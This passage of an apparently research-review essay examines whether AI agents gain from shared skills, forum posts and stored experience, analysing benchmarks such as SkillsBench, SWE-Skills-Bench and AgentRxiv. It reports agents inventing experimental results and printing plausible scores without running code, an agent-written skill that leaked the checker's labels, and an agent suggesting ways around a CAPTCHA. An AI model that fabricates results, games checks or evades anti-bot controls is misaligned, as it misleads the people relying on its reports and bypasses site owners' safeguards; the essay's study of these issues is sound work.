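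Yee and Koh's "skill cascades" track the spread of phrases, which doesn't show whether agents used a skill. They classified each cascade by keywords in the category of the community where the phrase first appeared. An agent that repeated a phrase from a skills forum counted as an adopter whether or not it had installed anything, while agents that installed the skill and never mentioned it were missed. Two agents can also come up with the same short phrase independently.

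Repeated exposure to a phrase made agents more likely to adopt it at first, with diminishing returns. Yee and Koh's fitted equation gives an agent just under a 1% chance of adopting a phrase with no recorded exposure, about 9% after ten exposures, and a peak of roughly 22% after 22. Their second model, fitted to a sample of 100 cascades, associates each further exposure with a 47% lower rate of adoption at any given moment. One possible reason is that agents inclined to repeat a phrase do so early, while the rest keep seeing it without adopting it. Both results describe only the spread of wording.

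Yee and Koh also looked for agents solving technical problems together. Of 60,045 technical threads, 164 had at least three agents, at least five comments, a technical keyword and a duration of at least half an hour. They scored each of these from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for containing code, up to 0.3 for the length and tone of the comments, 0.2 for including tests and 0.2 for code that a Python parser accepts. They set the threshold for success at 0.5, and 6.7% of the threads (about 11) met it.

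Threads with a single agent, matched for length and community, scored 0.88 standard deviations higher than the group threads (a Cohen's d of −0.88), which is a large gap. Yee and Koh warn that the group threads may have dealt with harder problems, since an easy one would not keep several agents busy for half an hour. The scoring is a bigger problem, because nobody checked whether a thread solved its problem, and a thread without code could score at most 0.3. If three agents had worked out the payments fix and explained it perfectly in a paragraph, the thread would have failed. The result is decent evidence that groups on Moltbook seldom produce tested code, but weak evidence about whether reading the forum helps an agent.

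### Copies of skills on GitHub

Skills are easier to trace than posts because people and agents copy them as files. For *From Registry to Repository* (2026), Gao, Baltes and colleagues collected 18,463 skills from skills.sh, a public registry, and 23,199 from 5,876 GitHub projects. The registry skills all had at least 20 installs by 4 March. The researchers looked for copies by matching skills by name and then comparing the text, and found 3,709 links between a project's skill and one in the registry. Two of them checked 30 of the most doubtful links by hand and judged 28 to be real copies.

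Someone had therefore found each of these skills and thought it worth keeping, which is stronger evidence than a friendly forum reply. Only 16% of the projects' skills traced to the registry. Most of the others seem to have been written locally, although the method misses copies that someone renamed or heavily rewrote.

About 70% of the copies were almost identical to the original. When people did adapt a skill, they often fitted it to their own project, in one case by replacing the name of one Android programming library with another. Among the 2,462 copied skills for software work, 53% never changed after being added to the project, and 40% of those unchanged copies had missed at least one later update to the original. Many deployed agents will therefore be running old versions, so a test that installs the registry's current versions may give its agent better or worse instructions than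 deployed agents have.

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 84,200 skills on GitHub up to April 2026, through 750,898 recorded changes. Most skills (58.5%) changed fewer than five times after they were created, while 4% changed more than 20 times. These figures probably overstate how often skills are revised, because the researchers left out skills with three or fewer recorded changes. Most revisions (83%) came within a week of the previous one, which may mean authors fix a skill soon after first using it and then leave it alone.

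Huang and colleagues found that 28.9% of skills did not state when an agent should use them, so an agent may overlook one of these even after the agent's owner has installed it. Only 35.2% included steps for checking the result, and 49.6% explained what to do when something failed. An agent can faithfully follow a skill that lacks these instructions without noticing that the job has gone wrong, much like the agent that accepted two thousand success codes without checking them.

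We don't know how many of these skills were written by agents. Gao et al. and Huang et al. studied the content and upkeep of skills, not whether a person or an agent drafted them. The account that uploaded a file doesn't show who wrote it, because a coding agent normally works under its owner's name. Some agents add a line to each change naming themselves as co-author. Counting those lines would give a minimum, but it would miss any skill that a person pasted in from an agent's answer.

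### Moltbook's present state and its rivals

Meta now owns Moltbook, and *Autoreflection* found it still running in July 2026. Most of the detailed evidence about its posts comes from its first weeks, before the sale, and the longest dataset ends in May. The February figures for spam and technical content may no longer hold.

Many imitators appeared soon after the launch. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* reports that members of these communities documented more than 130 platforms for agents, at least 40% of which soon stopped working. The others included The Colony, for longer and more reflective posts, and 4claw, for anonymous debate. New platforms are still appearing. In October, ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026), a machine-written news summary, announced The Collectives, billed as a better Moltbook, but a launch notice is not evidence that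 agents use the site. Closures matter for capability because an agent can't go back to a closed forum for advice.

### Records that would show adoption

Download logs would show how often agents and their owners find an item. Registries already count installs, which let Gao and colleagues set a minimum of 20. But an installed skill may never be opened, and an automated system that rebuilds its software every night may install the same skill hundreds of times. Logs that separated accounts and removed repeat installs would be more useful than a running total. The equivalent for forums is a record of agents' searches and the posts they opened afterwards.

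An agent's trajectory, the record of what it observed and did during a task, can show when the agent loaded a skill by opening its SKILL.md file. The trajectory should also record the exact version, since so many copies are out of date. The steps that follow show whether the agent applied the advice. In the payments case, a reader could check whether the agent's next program examined the body of each reply. If the agent opens the same skill again in a later session, it has kept the skill.

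Success rates before and after loading are harder to interpret. Agents tend to look for help when they are stuck, so those that fetch a post may fail more often than those that don't, even if the post helps. Comparing the same kind of job before and after a post appeared avoids some of this problem, but the agents may have switched to a new model in the meantime. A forum could measure the effect more reliably by hiding a new post for a few weeks from a random half of the agents whose searches match it, and comparing how many in each half finish the job.

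Different parties hold these records. The registry or forum has the downloads and searches, the agent's owner or the maker of its scaffold has the trajectories, and often only the owner knows whether a task, such as sending invoices, was completed. Joining the records would require a common label for each version of a skill or post. It would also require the owners' consent, because trajectories contain private files and messages.

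## Measuring the gain from a package of shared instructions

Without such records, the best evidence that shared material helps comes from controlled tests, in which researchers decide what an agent can read. Most of these tests use skills, because a skill is a folder of files that researchers can easily add to or remove from an agent's workspace. Most also build on *SkillsBench*, a benchmark whose latest version has 87 tasks in eight fields, from software engineering to natural science. The same agent attempts each task with and without skills.

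### How the test works

Each task has written instructions, a container, a reference solution and a checker. The container is a self-contained computer environment that holds the data files. The test software can rebuild it identically for every attempt. The reference solution, which the agent never sees, proves that the task is possible. The checker is a program that tests the agent's finished files.

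For each combination of model and scaffold, a task runs as follows:

1. The test software builds a fresh container. In one arm of the test it includes a folder of skills for the task, and in the other it leaves the folder out.
2. The agent reads the instructions, which never mention the skills. If it has any, it decides for itself whether to open them.
3. The agent works until it submits its files or runs out of time.
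4. The checker runs its tests, and the attempt passes only if every test succeeds.
5. The process repeats until each arm has three attempts, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

The pass rate is the average over the three attempts at each task, then over all the tasks. Testing 18 combinations of model and scaffold took 9,396 attempts.

To keep answers out of the skills, contributors had to write them for a whole class of problems, independently of the benchmark. Automated checks rejected any skill that contained the task's file names, constants, expected outputs or exact commands. A person then spent at least half an hour reviewing the submission. Only 87 of 400 submissions were accepted. Zhang and Long still found skills that supplied unstated grading rules.

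A skill can legitimately improve results by supplying a general method rather than the task's answer. One task requires an Excel workbook with pivot tables, which summarise data by category. Without the relevant skill, agents loaded the data correctly but rarely created real pivot tables from code. The skill sets out steps that would work on anyone's data, and with it the pass rate across all 18 combinations rose from 1.9% to 40.7%.

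### Gains by model and by field

On average, skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 pp. All 18 combinations improved, but by very different amounts. These six include both extremes:

| Model and scaffold | Without skills | With skills | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 pp | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 pp | 31.9% |
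| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 pp | 19.1% |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 pp | 38.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 pp | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 pp | 4.9% |

Normalized gain is the share of a model's failures that skills removed, and it can reverse a comparison made in percentage points. GPT-5.5 failed 48.5% of the time without skills. Skills cut that by 15.8 percentage points, so its normalized gain is 15.8/48.5, or 32.6%. MiniMax M2.7 gained slightly more in percentage points, but it failed 81.9% of the time without skills, so its normalized gain is only 20.5%.

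A weaker model with skills can outscore a stronger one without them. In the same scaffold, GLM 5.1 passed 58.4% of the time with skills, while GPT-5.5 passed 51.5% without them. MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9% with skills, and its successor, MiniMax M3, scored 29.7% without them. If a developer judged a model safe because it scored well below a more capable one, a good set of skills could close that gap.

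The scaffold affects the gain too. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 pp in Claude Code and 11.1 pp in OpenHands, although it opened the skills in slightly more of its attempts in OpenHands (74%, against 68%). The difference must therefore come mostly from what the agent did after opening them.

Skills lowered costs in some cases and raised them in others. Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands cost $22.70 per attempt without skills and $14.02 with them, or about $50 and $26 per solved task. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same scaffold, skills raised the cost per solved task from about $2.50 to $3.60.

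The gain varied by field, from 28.8 pp in natural science to 9.7 pp in mathematics and operations research. Cybersecurity gained 18.9 pp and software engineering 11.6 pp. The SkillsBench team suggests that models learn a lot about programming in training but less about specialised procedures, such as processing scientific signals. This is plausible, but the averages rest on few tasks. Software engineering has 16 tasks. In one, which involves replaying a language model's cache, skills raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4%. That task accounts for half of the field's gain, and the average gain on the other 15 was 6.2 pp.

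The cybersecurity figure is even less reliable because it covers only seven tasks. An intrusion-detection task rose from 0% to 81.5%, and if it is one of the seven, it accounts for 11.6 of the 18.9 points. At least some of the tasks are defensive, so the average is weak evidence of how much skills would help an agent break into a system.

### Tasks that skills made worse

The pass rate was lower with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was only 7.4 percentage points, or four of the 54 attempts at each task in each arm. Chance could easily produce some of these drops.

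The transcripts are better evidence that some of the harm is real. SkillsBench compared attempts with and without skills and found three recurring problems. Some skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do, some replaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen itself, and some led the agent to a tool it could not debug.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran the 87 tasks with three models in three scaffolds and found a clearer case, reported in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. The skills for an exam-scheduling task favour integer programming, an exact but demanding way of finding the best schedule. DeepSeek V4 Flash in the Codex scaffold solved the task in all three attempts without the skills, at least once by approximate search, but ran out of time in all three attempts with them. GPT-5.5 passed every attempt with the same skills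 and scaffold, and in one it switched to an approximate method after its solver had stopped.

Average gains in this rerun ranged from 4.6 to 19.5 percentage points across the nine combinations. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. With only three attempts per cell, some of those reversals must be luck, but the exam case shows that a sound skill can still be too difficult for a particular agent to use.

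### Popular skills for ordinary programming

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The study took 98 public programming skills from a marketplace's rankings and matched each to a real software project. A language model then wrote ten jobs for each skill, based on its stated purpose, and automatic tests for those jobs. Each of four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every job once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of attempts. The score was the share of tests passed, so partial success counted.

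The average score was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them. The two scores were identical in 69% of pairs. Han and colleagues classed four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no statistically significant effect. With a 5% chance of a false positive for each skill, 98 skills with no effect could produce about five significant results by chance. But the largest effects are probably real, because each was in the same direction in all four combinations.

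The most helpful skill, which raised scores by 17.7 points, covers a standard library for reading a program's settings. All 40 attempts with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 without it, and the other 20 often contained fragile substitutes. Since the jobs came from the skill itself, the tests may also have favoured that library. The most harmful skill, on asynchronous programming in Python, lowered scores by 17.0 points.

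Han and colleagues traced one kind of harm to templates. A job required four files in a folder called "ci". The relevant skill contained a template for this kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different folder, the one where GitHub normally looks for such files. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied that location and failed 14 of 16 tests. Without the skill, it had put the files in "ci" and passed all 16.

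A skill's benefit also depends on what the agent would have done without it. One software-testing skill raised GPT-5.4-mini's score in Codex by 41.3 points, mainly because it led the agent to install the project's missing components and run the tests. Without the skill, the agent did this in only four of ten jobs. The other three combinations of model and agent software already did so in nine or ten, and the skill had no reliable effect on them. Measuring the skill with only the first agent would make it seem extremely valuable.

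Several differences help explain why this study found a gain of 0.3 points when the average in *SkillsBench* was 16.6. The agents already passed three quarters of the tests, so they had less room to improve. All the tasks were in programming, where *SkillsBench* also found one of its smaller gains. Most importantly, the SkillsBench team rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, while Han and colleagues kept such tasks. The test software loaded the skill at the start of each assisted attempt, so failure to find it can't explain the result.

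### The same knowledge in a different layout

A skill can hold all its instructions in one long file or, like the PDF skill, keep SKILL.md short and put the details in other files. Anthropic recommends the second layout. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this advice on 82 of the SkillsBench tasks. They had an agent rewrite each task's skills in both layouts and checked that the two versions contained the same commands, limits and warnings. GPT-5.4 then attempted each task five times with each version and five times with no skill.

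It passed 29.0% of attempts with no skill, 42.0% with the single file and 46.1% with the divided version. On average, therefore, the content mattered more than the layout. The difference between layouts was 4.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±6.0, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The divided version did better on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and the same on 44.

Layout had a much clearer effect on how agents worked. With the single file, they opened an average of 1.2 skill files per attempt, mostly near the start. With the divided version, they opened 3.9 and returned to them later while checking and repairing their work. This seemed to help when the task gave quick feedback. On a task to reproduce a machine-learning method, the agent used a reference file to set up and run the supplied test, and went from passing none of five attempts to passing all five.

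Dividing the instructions lowered performance on some tasks that needed an exact output. To index a video tutorial, the agent had to transcribe the speech and produce a precisely formatted file. With the divided instructions, it got sidetracked fixing file paths and slow transcription software, and it passed two times in five, down from five in five.

*SkillsBench* offers weaker evidence that adding more material can reduce the gain. Scores rose by 18 to 19 percentage points on tasks with one to three skills, but by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. However, these are different tasks, and those that need many skills may be harder to help with.

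### Skills that agents write for themselves

People wrote or selected the skills in most of these tests. To find out whether agents could do this themselves, SkillsBench added an arm in which one agent wrote skills for a task and a second agent, starting afresh, tried to use them. The first agent could read the task and inspect its files but was told not to solve it.

The skills lowered pass rates in all three combinations the team tried. Compared with using no skills, the drop was 8.1 pp for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 pp for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 pp for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human-curated skills raised the same three agents' results by 18.2 to 24.8 pp.

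The team read a small number of transcripts, chosen because the results differed sharply between arms, and found several causes:

- **Unused skills.** In 10 of 12 transcripts from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second agent never looked at the skills.
- **Lost working time.** Claude's two agents shared a single attempt. On one task, writing the skill used up the attempt before the second agent had produced anything.
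- **Confident mistakes.** One skill stated that a 3D scan used millimetres and converted the units accordingly. The agents that used it gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The team later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, so this example is less damning than it looks.)
- **Leaked answers.** In the clearest success, the first agent had listed the faulty parts of a web page and every label the checker would look for. This skill would have been useless on any other page.

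These causes don't fully explain the losses. An unopened skill should leave the pass rate unchanged, not lower it by 11 points. The arm tested both the quality of the skills agents wrote and a particular way of producing them, which had its own practical problems.

### Refinement by trial and error

Agents do much better when they can test a skill before handing it over. In *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), several agents attempted a practice version of each task, using different plans. Another agent compared the successes with the failures and used the comparison to write a skill. A separate agent, which could read the records of those attempts but not the writer's reasoning, checked the skill for copied values and other faults. New agents then tried the skill, and the writer revised it where they went wrong. After two rounds of this, the final test used a version of the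 task that the writer had not seen.

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, used a similar process in October but also let the agent revise its own procedure for improving skills. Both teams tested on 83 SkillsBench tasks:

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 45.5% |
| Written by an agent without trials | 32.0% | 42.9% |
| Human-curated | 43.6% | 56.4% |
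| Refined with SkillEvolver | 56.9% | 54.5% |
| Refined with Skill∞ | not tested | 60.7% |

The comparisons are most reliable within a column. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that SkillsBench has changed its tasks between releases, so scores from different papers may not match.

In both columns, skills written without trials changed the agent's score by at most about 3 pp, so the losses of 8 to 11 pp in *SkillsBench* are not a general rule. SkillEvolver's large lead over human-curated skills disappeared with the newer model, while Skill∞ beat those skills by 4.3 pp and kept a similar lead when Tao and colleagues changed the model or the scaffold.

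That lead was uneven across fields. On the five maths tasks, agents scored 92% with refined skills and 40% with human-curated ones. Without those tasks, the overall lead would shrink to about 1.3 percentage points. Human-curated skills did better in natural science, finance and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the pass rate was 51.4% with either refined skills or no skills, and 68.6% with human-curated skills.

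The agents also had an advantage over the human authors. Skill∞ could read the tests and reference solutions for its practice tasks, and each practice task closely resembled its counterpart in the final test. Contributors to *SkillsBench* had to write for a general class of problems. The comparison therefore shows what an agent can do when it can practice on similar tasks and check its work, but not that agents write better skills than people under the same conditions.

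If an agent writes down only what its model already knows, another agent on the same model has little to gain. But if it records what failed and what fixed the problem, as in the payments case, it can save the reader that trial and error. It matters whether anyone tried the advice before posting it, so the poor results for untested skills are not a good reason to assume that agents' posts add nothing.

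Most deployed agents would struggle to refine a skill thoroughly because they rarely have practice versions of a job or an automatic checker. An agent sending invoices, for example, may learn of a failure only when a customer complains. But refining a skill with SkillEvolver cost $3.92 per task, so one person with a good checker could do it for a few dollars and post the result for every agent to use.

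### From chosen skills to public ones

The SkillsBench figures do not show what agents would gain from an open forum, because the team chose both the skills and the tasks. It scored public skills for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and drew the benchmark's skills from the best quarter. Those skills average 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Contributors also had to show that each task was much easier with its skills. The right skills were already in the container during the test, so agents did not have to search a large collection for them.

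Cheng and colleagues measured part of the difference this makes. For the 23 tasks that come with a single skill, they looked for alternatives among 37,596 public skills from ClawHub and a registry for Claude Code plugins. A language model ranked the candidates by relevance, and agents attempted each task with the benchmark's own skill and with the public ones. The results for the top-ranked public skill were:

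| Model and scaffold | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Top-ranked public skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% |

GPT-5.5 gained 5.8 percentage points from the public skill, less than half the 13.0 it gained from the benchmark's skill. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gained 11.6 points from the public skill and 15.9 from the benchmark's. Qwen3.5-27B did slightly worse with the public skill than with none, but the difference is only two attempts out of 69.

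Even these public skills were easier for the agent to find and use than most shared material. Each had at least 100 downloads, a strong model had picked it for the task, and the instructions directed the agent to use it. A forum post may have had no readers, and an agent must find it among thousands of others and decide whether to trust it.

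## Measuring the gain from other agents' experience

A skill is written advice, but much of what agents learn is recorded only in their trajectories, which their owners usually discard. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, collected successful trajectories from dozens of models, put them in a searchable store and measured how much they helped other models. The researchers filled the store themselves, using two benchmarks, but it resembles a public pool in that many different agents contribute and any of them can read what the others left.

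### How the store works

ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as cleaning an apple and putting it on a table. WebArena has working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map, where an agent carries out written instructions. Kim and colleagues built a store for each benchmark from training tasks and tested on separate tasks.

A whole trajectory is long, and most of it is irrelevant to an agent that is stuck halfway through a job. The software therefore cuts each one into short, overlapping pieces:

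1. At every step of a successful attempt, it takes the task description, the previous five steps and what the agent sees now, and turns this text into an embedding.
2. Next to the embedding, it stores what the agent did over the following five steps.
3. When another agent works on a new task, a language model acting as a planner decides at each step whether to look for help.
4. If it does, the software embeds the new agent's situation in the same way and finds the 20 most similar situations in the store.
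5. The agent receives one piece, showing what an earlier agent did next in a similar position.

In the simple version, the agent gets the most similar piece, which may not be the most useful, so Kim and colleagues also trained programs to rank the 20 candidates. They had an agent attempt a training task alone, put it back at a random point in that attempt, gave it a stored piece and let it finish. The change in its score measured how useful the piece was. This produced 3,550 examples for ALFWorld but only 290 for WebArena. The rankers used 44 features of each match, including the length of the record and the benchmark scores of the model that produced it.

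### Gains on chores and websites

The 34 models that used the store ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Opus 4.6. They divided the test tasks among themselves, and the results are averages over five runs with different divisions:

| Setup | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld steps | WebArena success | WebArena steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| Most similar piece | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
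| Best learned ranker | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 19.9 |

On ALFWorld, the store added 8.0 percentage points with simple search and 17.2 with the best of three rankers, which reached 64.3%. The other two reached 57.2% and 58.6%. Because the best ranker was identified on the test tasks themselves, 64.3% is probably slightly too high. WebArena's test had only 88 tasks, and the store raised the average number solved from 16 to 18, a gain that disappeared with one of the three rankers.

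Part of the ALFWorld gain came from a specialized model rather than from general-purpose agents helping one another. The benchmark's creators had trained this model for these chores, and it supplied about 78% of the pieces in that store but only about 35% of those retrieved. Another 32% of the retrieved pieces came from 31 models that had together contributed only 1.4% of the store. A small contributor can evidently matter a good deal if its records fit situations that the rest of the store does not cover.

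### Whose records help, and on which tasks

Records from stronger models were not noticeably more helpful to other models than records from weaker ones. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues compared one model's success when it retrieved the other's records with its success without the store. The correlation between this gain and the difference in the two models' general ability was at most 0.09 and not statistically significant. This is not very surprising, because the store held only successful attempts, and a route to the fridge that works is equally useful whichever model found it. The comparison is also rough, because each model retrieved the other's records on only some of the tasks in its baseline. A gain appeared in 51% of pairs with simple search and 61% with the best ranker.

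Records of other types of chore also helped in ALFWorld, which has six types. Agents succeeded 47% of the time without a store, 60% when they could retrieve only records of other types, 63% with records of the same type and 65% with the whole store. However, chores of different types share many steps, such as finding an object or opening a fridge. On 47 WebArena tasks, agents succeeded 19% of the time with records of other types, 28% with records of the same type and 30% with the whole store. Kim and colleagues give no success rate without the store for those 47 tasks, so it is unclear whether records of other types helped.

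They also tested the case where another agent had already solved the same task. GPT-OSS 20B, working alone on WebArena, succeeded 16.6% of the time. The normal store raised this to 20.0%, and adding records of the exact test tasks raised it to 40.4%. On ALFWorld the three figures were 20.1%, 34.3% and 38.7%. Most of the gain on ALFWorld's chores therefore came from stored methods, while most of the gain on WebArena's websites came from stored answers. Each figure comes from a single run. In another of the paper's tests, the same model scored 25.2% alone on ALFWorld, which suggests that single runs can be several points off.

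On ALFWorld, success rose steadily as the store grew from a tenth of the records to all of them. On WebArena, success dipped with half the records and reached 20.9% with all of them. The researchers suggest that a medium-sized store may offer plausible records without reliably including good ones. With 88 tasks, the dip could also be due to chance.

The store reduced the amount of text processed per solved task, although retrieved text usually lengthened the prompts. The reduction was about a third on both benchmarks for GPT-OSS 20B, and 28% on ALFWorld and 11% on WebArena for Qwen3-32B. These reductions look somewhat overstated, because the count covers the calls in which the agent chose an action, which apparently leaves out the planner's calls, and it doesn't include the processing needed to produce the records.

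### An agent's own notes and other agents' notes

Kim and colleagues' baseline agents had no memory of earlier tasks, but many deployed agents keep notes. For those agents, the gain from a shared pool is what other agents' experience adds to their own. Two studies from October 2026 measured this gain.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, had agents write short lessons from both successes and failures. Each agent kept its full notes to itself and contributed versions without the original task or answer to a shared collection. The software linked related lessons and favoured those that had come before successful attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna then answered 301 questions from GAIA, the benchmark of general-assistant tasks:

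| Memory available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| Own lessons only | 46.8% |
| Shared lessons only | 50.8% |
| Both | 52.2% |

In tests by Li and colleagues, shared lessons added 5.3 percentage points to the score of an agent that already had its own lessons, and 2.7 to that of an agent with none. Their figures show that shared lessons contributed more than an agent's own, although the researchers conclude the opposite. All five rival memory systems they tested scored 0.7 to 6.3 points below the agent with no memory, including AgentKB, which was designed for sharing between agents.

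The differences are small enough for chance to matter. In a separate test on 45 questions, Li and colleagues changed two settings without changing the retrieved lessons, and accuracy still moved by 7 to 11 points. Chance should matter less with 301 questions, but using both kinds of memory instead of none added only 12 correct answers.

In *MemCo*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit on ALFWorld. They ran four agents on the same model, Qwen3-32B, and gave each one experience in a different part of the benchmark. The software turned the agents' records into general procedures, such as cleaning an object before putting it away, and shared those supported by enough attempts. In unfamiliar rooms, agents succeeded 89.6% of the time with only their own memory, 97.1% with only the shared memory and 97.9% with both. Since every agent ran on the same model, the gain from adding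 shared memory must come from the other agents' experience or from the way the software processed it.

The gain depended heavily on how the records were processed. When Liao and colleagues simply pasted five of the agent's own records and five shared ones into the prompt, success in unfamiliar rooms was about 82%, close to the 80% without any memory. Their full system gave the agent less text but matched it to the agent's current state, progress and goal. The full system did not help on every task. On a set of planning puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 57.8% without memory and 55.6% with the system.

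Some studies can't separate the effect of an agent's own experience from the effect of other users' experience. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tests a pool of experience shared between users, but one of its comparisons measures both effects together. A gain in that comparison could come entirely from the agent's own experience.

### Laboratories that read each other's papers

An earlier experiment shows how easily the benefit of memory can be mistaken for the benefit of sharing. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built a server where teams of agents could post research papers and search for one another's. Each team, or "laboratory", read the literature, planned an experiment, wrote and ran the code, and produced a paper. It had to find prompting techniques that would make a small model, GPT-4o mini, better at MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

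GPT-4o mini initially scored 70.2%. Over 40 papers, a laboratory that read five earlier agent papers before each new project found a technique that raised the score to 78.2%. When the agents could read human research but not earlier agent papers, progress stalled at 73.4% to 73.8% after about ten papers. The comparison included only one laboratory, so the difference of more than 4 points shows the value of remembering its own work.

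Schmidgall and Moor then ran three laboratories at once, each able to read the others' papers. The best technique reached 79.8%, but the laboratories had written 120 papers instead of 40, at a total cost of $280 instead of $92. It is better to compare the average of the three laboratories' best results, 78.7%, with the 77.4% averaged by three other laboratories that worked separately. Assuming these also wrote 40 papers each, sharing between laboratories added about 1.3 percentage points, or six or seven maths problems.

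Sharing did bring good results sooner. The three connected laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single one needed 23.

The best scores are somewhat inflated because the laboratories tried many techniques on the same 500 problems and reported the highest result. With 120 attempts instead of 40, the highest score is likely to be higher by luck alone. Schmidgall and Moor also tested the single laboratory's best technique, which makes the model follow several lines of reasoning and combine them, on other kinds of questions. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical exam questions and from 36.4% to 38.9% on graduate-level science questions. This suggests the technique is general, although it uses more computation per question.

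The researchers also had to check every reported accuracy by hand. Some papers contained invented results, and some programs printed plausible scores without running the experiment. A laboratory that reads such a paper may build its next project on a technique that never worked.

These laboratories all had the same goal and ran on the same model. Work in 2026 then moved to mixed groups of models with different tasks, as in Kim and colleagues' store, and to platforms that outsiders could join.

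### A mathematical record built up by many agents

EinsteinArena is an open platform where anyone can enter an agent to work on unsolved mathematical problems. Each problem has a public program that checks and scores solutions, a leaderboard, and a discussion board. Agents can download earlier solutions and continue from them. By May 2026, agents on the platform had produced 12 results that beat the previous best by people or AI.

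The best-known record concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows it, but AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 2025, and EinsteinArena initially asked for 594. The checker added up all the overlaps between spheres, so a score of zero meant a valid arrangement. Progress came in stages:

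1. Agents posted arrangements of 594 spheres with small overlaps and made many slight adjustments, but their scores reached a plateau.
2. One submission got past the plateau with a different kind of arrangement.
3. Agents called CHRONOS, alpha_omega_agents and KawaiiCorgi submitted refined versions. They kept the same pattern of 17,088 critical pairs of spheres and reduced the overlap by many orders of magnitude.
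4. KawaiiCorgi's final version had no overlap, which raised the record to 594.
5. Further constructions up to 600 shared a regular core of 496 spheres. The arrangement of 604 added 108 spheres to this core, most of them in positions outside the regular grid.

The people running the platform also contributed by upgrading the checker to 80 digits of precision, because ordinary computer arithmetic was too imprecise to tell a tiny overlap from none.

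A second problem, about how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, progressed in a similar way. Agents started from two earlier AI systems' solutions, which divided the function into 50,000 intervals. One agent doubled the number of intervals, and several others refined the result. ClaudeExplorer, one of the agents that refined it, then raised the number to 400,000 and set the record. The agents also discussed methods on the board, including a standard technique for maximising a ratio, and several reported better scores after using that technique.

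The platform's researchers traced which agents had built on others' work by comparing the numerical features of each submission with those of earlier ones. They chose the similarity threshold by hand, and two agents could arrive at similar arrangements independently. But the shared pattern of 17,088 pairs and the public files and discussion make borrowing by far the most likely explanation.

The case shows that agents use one another's work to solve problems that earlier efforts had not solved, but it does not measure the pool gain, because the researchers did not run isolated agents with the same total computation. A single agent with all of that computation might also have reached 604, or it might have stayed on the plateau at 594. Even the total is hard to establish, because each participant chose a model and paid for its use.

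Sharing is also unusually safe here because an agent can use the checker to test a downloaded arrangement in moments. Advice about an online service is harder to check.

### Advice that failed on another machine

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case in which the advice depended on the agent's surroundings. Two OpenClaw agents, Doug and Mira, both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 but on separate machines. Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira.

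Doug sent a one-line download command and suggested using a browser. Mira's machine had no browser, and the command produced only a 1.9-kilobyte file, suspiciously small for a paper. Mira opened the file and found a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. After Mira reported this, Doug posted its own browser settings and offered three alternatives: ask a person for the file, solve the CAPTCHA in a browser, or use a different address for the same site. The different address worked.

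The original advice was correct for Doug, and it would probably have passed any review that did not try it on Mira's machine. It became useful only because Mira inspected the file and could ask a follow-up question. An agent that took the finished download as proof of success would have repeated the mistake of the agent that sent two thousand invoices and counted the success codes. On a forum, the first agent can answer questions if it is still around, but the author of a skill file has to anticipate differences between machines.

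This was a single exchange that the researchers had prompted. They did not test whether Mira would have found the second address alone, and Claude Opus 4.6 might well have done so.

### What each design can measure

The six cases differ in what agents shared and, more importantly, in what the researchers compared it with:

| Case | What agents shared | Who could read it | Check on success | Comparison |
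|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pieces of successful attempts | 34 models in the experiment | Benchmark's checker | Same group of models without the store |
| Li and colleagues | Lessons from successes and failures | Agents in the experiment | Benchmark's answers | No memory, and own memory only |
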